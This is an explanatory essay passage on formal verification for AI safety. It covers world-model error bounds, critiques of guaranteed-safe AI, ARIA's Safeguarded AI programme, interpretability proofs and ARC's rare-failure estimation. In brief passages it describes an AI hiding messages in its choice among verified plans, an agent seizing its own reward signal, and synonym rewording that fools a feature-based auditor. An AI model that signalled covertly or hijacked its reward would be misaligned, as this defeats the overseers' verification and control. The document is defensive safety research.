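Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the world model, the probability of a disaster is at most one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. In that case the proof tells us nothing, so we have to allow for a probability of up to 1. The overall limit is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. A proof a thousand times stronger would lower the limit only from 1.0001% to 1.0000001%. Reducing the doubt about the model from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to about 0.1%. The true risk may be smaller, since a wrong model does not always lead to a disaster, but someone needs evidence for that too.

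Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula in a footnote. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan with a proof of safety will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

For a system that takes one step a second, with ε at one in a million, this gives 99.6% for an hour, 91.7% for a day and 54.6% for a week. The group therefore suggests approving the AI for a limited period and then verifying it again. But a series of short approvals has the same total risk as a single long approval unless each check uses new information about whether the model still fits the world.

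A runtime monitor can provide this information by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and it can switch to a backup system when they differ. This works well when a small error appears before a large one, as when a car brakes slightly less than expected. It doesn't help if the first sign of the error is the disaster itself, such as the release of a dangerous virus.

The group also argues that an AI system capable of carrying out a dangerous plan must predict the world well, so if such a system is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But the system needs to predict only that one plan will work, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan it might propose. The system's knowledge may also remain in its weights, where nobody can audit it.

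### Physical complexity and missing data

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon build world models for the threats that matter most. One of his examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect people, scientists would need to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, with two billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

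The simulation would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. Dickson notes that when Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that level of detail, a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's co-authors, answers him and other critics. It argues that a world model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature, and proving this may not require exact starting data. Abstract interpretation applies the same principle to software, using intervals that contain every possible value.

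The reply applies this to viruses. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, scientists could pair each protein it codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair would let the virus in. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds on their surfaces, there would be 30,000 pairs to model, each in a tiny patch of cell membrane. The method would wrongly reject some useful products, such as gene therapies that have to enter cells.

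This is a good answer to the claim that only a full simulation would be enough. But the guarantee would need a reliable limit on the error in each prediction about a pair of proteins, and the reply acknowledges that the wider screening system it proposes is beyond current capabilities. The method also covers only one route to harm. A virus could destroy crops without infecting people, and Dickson points out that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert harmful DNA into human cells.

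### Whether the framework only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much for it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

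Moving a problem is useful if the new problem is easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, engineers understand the physics of a power grid far better than the inside of a neural network that plans the grid's output. But a world model for a chatbot would have to cover how millions of readers might use its answers, and building that model is at least as hard as understanding the chatbot. The objection is therefore much stronger for some uses of AI than for others.

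The reply adds that any approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one states them explicitly so people can examine them. That is an advantage, but a guarantee of "one in a million" can seem more certain than it is if readers overlook that the model may be wrong.

### Precedents and design

Dickson also argues that if proofs about the physical behaviour of machines were practical, engineers would already have produced some because they would be so valuable, but he found no examples. NASA engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the guarantee covered only bugs in the software. In one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission will fail, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

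Proofs about physical behaviour exist if we count those that depend on a model, such as the proof that a simulated aircraft lands safely when its camera estimates meet a contract. Dickson would describe these proofs as guarantees about approximations. He says he would find the proposals much more reasonable if they promised only rough estimates of failure rates. This criticism applies more to Tegmark and Omohundro, because Dalrymple and colleagues accept limits on probability as well as absolute proofs.

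Omohundro replied to Dickson that the lack of precedents matters less now that AI is making proofs easier to produce and attackers more dangerous. He also argued that engineers don't have to verify existing machines, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Programmers avoid the limits of Rice's theorem in the same way, by writing programs they can verify.

This is convincing for things that people build. Engineers can replace a complicated chip with a simpler one, but they can't redesign the human immune system to make it easier to model. Omohundro noted that physicists already have a theory that covers all everyday matter. Critics in the same discussion replied that knowing the laws is not enough, since scientists still need measurements to describe something as familiar as the freezing of water.

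Two of Dickson's other objections concern timing and trust. He expects an AI system able to build the necessary world models to be too dangerous to wait for. The reply proposes narrower AI assistants that would help experts write the models and look for mistakes in them, and people would audit the result.

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof covers. The reply suggests cryptographic methods that link a proof to a particular device. These help only if the hardware is trustworthy. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so that it can no longer identify itself as genuine.

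### Bounded and open-ended targets

Much of the disagreement comes from treating very different goals as one proposal. Some targets have exact definitions and depend on a small part of the world, while others involve almost everything:

| Target | What someone has to define | What the world model has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can log in without a valid password or key | Valid credentials | The computer and the attacker's access to it |
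| A DNA synthesiser never makes a sequence on a list | The list and what counts as a match | The synthesiser |
| A DNA synthesiser never makes anything harmful | Harm to living things | Much of biology |
| A chatbot never causes harm | Harm of every kind | How people might act on its answers |

Dalrymple and colleagues give examples of both kinds of DNA target. In one passage they suggest synthesisers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". In a longer example, the AI has to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a limit. Dickson's objection about simulating bodies applies to the longer example. A commenter on his post was right that it doesn't apply to a fixed list of pathogens, since comparing two sequences needs no simulation.

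The narrower proof is weaker because an attacker could get around the list while the theorem about it remained true. If the synthesiser refuses any order that contains a listed stretch of DNA, the attacker could order an unlisted sequence that codes for the same protein. The genetic code has about three ways on average to write each building block of a protein, so a protein with 100 building blocks has around 10^47 possible DNA sequences. The machine could instead work out which protein the DNA codes for and compare it with a list of proteins, but the attacker could then change a few building blocks that don't affect how the protein works.

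The login example has a similar limit. Tegmark and Omohundro say it's quite easy to specify that nobody gains access without valid credentials. But an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials.

Open-ended safety properties are hard to prove even when they involve only software. A programmer can prove that a program never overwrites another program's memory. But proving that its messages never trigger an unknown bug in another computer on the internet would require a description of every computer it might contact. A program that sent no messages would avoid this problem but would be useless for many jobs.

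In their reply to the critics, supporters of the proposal accept much of this. They say the approach best suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as managing power grids and supply chains, and does not suit chatbots. The approach is meant to contain AI that is too dangerous for people to use directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new laws of physics.

Even a bounded task might give such an AI some unwanted influence, because it could hide a message in its choice of answer. If 1,024 plans would pass the verifier, choosing one of them can convey 10 bits. The remedy suggested in the reply is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, which leaves the AI with at most one bit, since it can only answer or decline. Few practical tasks have a single correct answer, so the reply also includes a looser limit on the number of choices.

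### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put this approach into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple was its first director. According to Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), it originally had two aims. The first was to demonstrate that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The second was to use that demonstration to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

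ARIA has since changed all three parts of the programme:

| Part | Original plan | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs | Support for controlling physical systems | Wider scope and more money |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the AI | Cancelled in late 2025, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | Energy networks, clinical trials and other physical systems | New funding moved to cybersecurity in 2026 |

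In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason for the change in applications. ARIA had originally assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that this was false.

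Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme was created partly to put gatekeepers around powerful AI, but it has made this less of a priority and now concentrates on using AI to make other systems more secure. These decisions reflect politics and the pace of AI development, so they are not evidence that gatekeepers cannot work.

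ARIA chose cybersecurity partly because it is a bounded problem. An attack made purely by sending data to a computer can succeed only if the computer's code or hardware does something its designers did not intend. If engineers can specify the permitted behaviour and prove that the system stays within it, such attacks cannot succeed. ARIA excludes deception of staff, configuration mistakes, tampering with suppliers and physical eavesdropping. It estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost would remain even if the programme succeeded completely.

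The agency also recognises that a proof may use an incomplete specification or overlook a real method of attack. The call for proposals therefore describes eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and an independent team then attacks it for a week to test the assumptions that the proof cannot test. The last week is for reviewing the results and the next target.

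ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, so it is too early to judge them.

The earlier work has produced more groundwork than finished systems. ARIA lists 22 projects on the underlying theory. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding for the original applications. One team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the process, and is now working with companies on products. ARIA's accounts of the programme describe no completed demonstration of an AI system running a real physical process under such a guarantee.

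Other projects have demonstrated separate parts of the framework. The seL4 helicopter project showed that verified software can withstand expert attackers, and the proof about Signal showed that AI can carry out most of the verification. The reply to the critics also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers modelled the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a simplified world model can be useful, but nobody has proved a limit on the model's error, so it does not provide a guarantee.

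## Whether there is a theory of intelligence for proofs to rest on

Machine learning produced capable systems without the predictive theory of intelligent behaviour that Harper had called for. Some researchers now look for such a theory by studying how those systems work internally, and others try to derive one from mathematics.

### Trained models as natural objects

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argued in Communications of the ACM (2022) that AI was becoming an "ersatz" natural science. Engineers normally design things for a purpose, but the developers of large language models often learned what their models could do only after building them. For example, researchers found that GPT-3 answered reasoning questions better when the prompt included "Let's think step by step", though nobody had designed it to.

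Kambhampati compared the new field with biology, which explains organisms without proving theorems about them. He thought large learned models were unlikely to support provable guarantees of accuracy, transparency or fairness. People cannot prove their decisions correct either, but they face fines, censure and prison, and he asked what the equivalent would be for AI.

The natural science Kambhampati describes studies a solution that already exists, whereas Harper's was meant to provide a theory of the problem, meaning what happens around a robot and what the robot has to do about it. Studying the solution might supply the "Understand" step that training leaves out of Run-Understand-Debug-Edit. But even complete knowledge of how a pedestrian detector works would not tell anyone which images contain pedestrians.

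Kambhampati expected at least a qualitative understanding of how to get good performance from these models. A proof needs more, because a verifier can only use exact statements.

### What interpretability can predict

People working on mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network has learned. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to imitate one layer of the model using a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Software labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it, so one feature might get the label "Golden Gate Bridge".

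Ladner and Althoff tested whether these interpretations survive a change of wording. In their example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features related to disease, and an auditor reading them would refuse the request. After someone replaces a few words with synonyms, the active features relate to workplace culture instead, and the auditor would allow it.

Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after changes in wording in five small open models. In the worst layer of GPT-2, only about 8 or 9 of the 20 remained in the top 20 after one word was replaced, and about 2 remained after the whole sentence was rephrased. With a different kind of imitation network for the same model, about 16 and 11 remained, respectively. Some of this change may be accurate, since GPT-2 itself may process the new wording differently. They also retrained one imitation network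 to make it easier to verify, which cut the proven limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, they could not prove that more than 2 or 3 of the 20 features would stay active.

Feature labels are therefore useful hypotheses, but they are not yet reliable enough to be premises in a safety proof.

### Whether findings carry over to other models

A finding about one neural network may not apply to another, whereas a measurement of one electron applies to the rest because all electrons are alike. Two networks that learn the same task from different random starting points can end up with very different weights, and developers keep replacing their models with new ones. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) lists work on a broader range of models among the field's unfinished tasks.

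Even a single network may not have a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports tests on networks so small that a computer could list every candidate explanation. Several parts of a network could reproduce the same behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still leaves open whether researchers should expect only one correct description.

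Having more than one explanation is a bigger problem for science than for proof, because an engineer can use any explanation that leads to a valid proof of the property. It matters more whether an explanation of one model carries over to another, but researchers can test this. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses the similarity of two models' internal representations to estimate whether they share an interpretation.

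### Theories of agents from first principles

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, wants a theory that doesn't depend on any particular model. In an interview with Will Petillo, she describes an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses those models to plan for the long term. This description covers people and possible aliens as well as AI. In her "learning-theoretic agenda", she aims to turn it into an exact definition and prove what follows from it.

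She argues that trial and error can produce capable agents without any theory, as evolution produced the human brain. But she sees no similar process that pulls agents toward human values, so people may learn to build powerful agents long before they can make them safe. Training on human data helps, but an AI system strong enough to defend against dangerous AI would have to act in situations very unlike that data. Nobody has a theory that predicts whether it would still behave well in those situations.

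Kosoy does not concentrate on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's models, because nobody can explain mathematically why it works so well. Its developers found many of the important details by trying things out. For support vector machines, an older method, mathematicians can by contrast prove that learning succeeds under certain conditions. She hopes someone will find a similar theory of deep learning, which she could combine with her own.

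One starting point for this work is a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores an agent, π, by the reward it can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of its shortest program. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple environments count most. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined in 2000, gets the highest possible score, but nobody can build it because it would need unlimited computation.

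Soares and Fallenstein consider this measure the right type of result but find two faults in it. It treats the agent as separate from its environment, whereas a real computer is part of the world it reasons about. It also counts only the rewards the agent observes, so an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal can score well without doing anything useful.

They call their research programme "highly reliable agent design". It covers how an agent should model a world that contains it, make decisions, and reason about mathematical facts it has no time to work out. It also covers how an agent can trust a more capable successor, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises. They want to state exactly what problem an intelligent system solves, and then explain why a particular system can be expected to solve it.

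They use chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to search the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea explains what practical chess programs approximate.

Machine learning has made this example less clear-cut. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The network learned from positions that the researchers had evaluated with Stockfish, a program that does search. Shannon's idea was therefore needed to produce the training data, but it explains little about how the network chooses a move.

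### Doubts about agent theory

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given MIRI a grant, published a sceptical assessment of this research by the head of its technical AI safety work. The assessment estimated a 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and little other alignment research took place. Allowing for other research lowered the estimate to about 10%.

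The assessment's main objection was that it had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system. It also noted that few AI researchers supported the programme. Training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of seemed more promising.

Supporters can answer that basic science often has uses nobody predicted, and that Shannon's tree was useful even though no program could search all of it. The lack of supporters is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to the same assessment, MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance that most philosophers had ignored. Kosoy also thinks a theory should be as general as possible because future AI may use different algorithms from today's.

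Events since 2017 have mostly supported the doubts about applicability. The most capable systems are trained networks, and their developers do not use axioms like AIXI's to find or fix faults. But the developers also have no theory that predicts how their systems will behave in new situations, which is what a theory of intelligence was wanted for. Kosoy says MIRI itself turned to outreach and policy because it did not expect to have enough time to finish the theory. She expected dangerous AI to be decades away, and she thinks delaying it through regulation helps only if people use the extra time well.

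The two sides would accept different things as success:

| View | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Interpretability research | An explanation of a trained model that correctly predicts its behaviour on new inputs |
| Kosoy | A formal definition of an agent, with theorems about what agents can learn and do |
| Soares and Fallenstein | An exact statement of the problem, and a reason to expect a given system to solve it |
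| Open Philanthropy's assessment | Axioms that help someone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system |

The two kinds of research also depend on each other. An auditor who searches a network for a dangerous goal needs a definition of "goal" that refers to something inside the network, and agent theory has not yet provided one. But for a narrow task with an exact specification, an interpretation can already contribute to a proof.

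### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models differed only in their random starting points and averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers then tried to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all possible inputs.

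They worked out the algorithm by studying one model. A transformer's attention gives each number in the input a weight, then combines information from the numbers in proportion to those weights. In this model, increasing a number by 1 multiplied its weight by about 3.4. For the input 50, 49, 20, 7, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49. The model then copies whichever number gets the most attention into its output. They confirmed by measurement that the other 150 models worked the same way.

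The simplest proof ignores all this and runs the model on each of the 64^4 inputs, about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, most of which use some part of the interpretation. They estimated a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it:

| Proof | Average lower bound on accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
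| Check simplified inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also take the worst case of separate parts | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a correction for averages | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For the input 50, 12, 31, 7, it checks simpler inputs such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7, which keep the largest and last numbers but contain at most three different numbers. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original. There are at most 64^3, or about 262,000, combinations of three numbers to check, and the proof can reuse many intermediate results. But it must count an input as wrong if the model fails on any simpler version of that input, so the bound is lower than the true accuracy.

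The shorter proofs divide the calculation into parts and assume the worst case for each part separately. As with the intervals that put x − x between −10 and 10, this allows combinations that can never occur. Moving the average effect of one part into another before taking the worst case removes some of these combinations, which raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

Running a model this small on every input is easy. With 20 numbers instead of four, there would be about 10^36 inputs, too many for anyone to run. The second proof would need only about 25 times as many operations, though its bound might be looser.

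These proofs also give one answer to the worry that findings about one model may not carry over to another. The mathematical argument holds for any weights in a transformer of this design, and a computer recalculates the bound for each new model. If a model used a different algorithm, the bound would still hold but would be weak. Bound propagation, by contrast, doesn't require interpreting the model, but in practice it usually covers only a small region around one input.

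*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading interpretations, since a better interpretation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this: with the method held fixed, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted the simplified description more closely.

A bound on accuracy is still weaker than a safety property, because accuracy is an average. The task was also unusually easy to specify, because everyone agrees on which of four numbers is largest.

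### Larger models and accumulated errors

Part of any network looks like noise to the people interpreting it. This noise may do little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way it could combine. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error in the product of the matrices was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound useless.

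*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how this happens across layers. A crosscoder is an imitation network that covers many layers of a model at once. The paper describes how to turn one into a proof automatically, which would remove the need to write each proof by hand. If a layer can multiply an existing error by up to K and adds an error of its own, then

new error ≤ K × old error + added error.

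With K = 3 and an added error of 0.01 per layer, the limit reaches about 295 after ten layers. In experiments on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave informative bounds for single layers but none for the whole model.

Researchers can get further by changing the model and narrowing the claim. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) modified a GPT-2-sized model and replaced some of its attention components with short, readable programs. A solver then verified an explanation of how one small part of the model closes quotation marks. The proof covers 1,280 prompts, few enough to test directly, but it also shows that small changes to the model's final internal values would not alter the result. Testing could not establish that, because there are infinitely many such changes.

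### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, does not expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the difficulty is having to prove that noise contains no hidden pattern. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors, each either +1 or −1. Without more information, a proof must allow for a total as large as 10,000. If the signs are random and independent, the total will typically be about 100.

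A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate by assuming that there is no pattern until someone points one out. The estimate may change when new information appears, and it guarantees nothing. ARC's estimate for the model that finds the largest of four numbers came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

Mathematicians often reason this way. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses the example of whether a number has an even or an odd number of prime factors. If each number were like an independent coin toss, the counts of the two kinds would differ by only about 32,000 among the first billion numbers. More precisely, the difference should never grow much faster than the square root of how many numbers are counted. That statement is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians have believed for more than a century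 without a proof.

ARC measures how much an explanation accounts for by adding two quantities in bits: the information in the explanation, and how surprising the behaviour remains once you know it. Its example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations:

| Explanation | Its own information | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
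| The last gate is an OR, which is true three-quarters of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| One half of the circuit always gives the opposite of the other half, and the last gate is an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof. In other cases the best explanation may leave some surprise, and ARC would still accept it.

### Estimating rare failures

The Alignment Research Center wants to use these explanations to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Their joint probability is 10^−18, so random testing would need about 10^18 runs to observe the catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million runs.

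The estimate depends on the events being independent. If the same unusual input causes all three, the catastrophe has a probability of one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A proof would have to rule out such a common cause, whereas a heuristic explanation is only as reliable as the search for one.

The best results so far are for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. Suppose a ReLU unit takes two independent standard normal inputs, multiplies them by 3 and 4, and adds the results. The sum is normal with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the unit's average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 2.0. After the first layer the values are no longer exactly normal, so the method tracks more statistics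 to correct for this.

For networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, random sampling needed about 1,000 times as much computation as the new method to reach the same accuracy. With four layers it needed 10 to 100 times as much, but with eight layers the most detailed version of the new method did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at rare events. It estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 test runs, which would almost always find no such event.

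Training gives weights a structure that these calculations leave out. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained models, includes one with only 432 parameters, and ARC would consider just matching random sampling on it a major breakthrough. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports more success with language models of one to four layers, where several methods estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did. The best method still ran the model, on inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely.

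ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training, because someone could disguise a finished network so well that no practical analysis would reveal how it works. The resulting explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard for people to read, in which case only an algorithm could use it as a theory. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it in an estimate. The method also needs a mathematical function that scores how good or bad an output is, and ARC has recently spent very little time on what that function should be.
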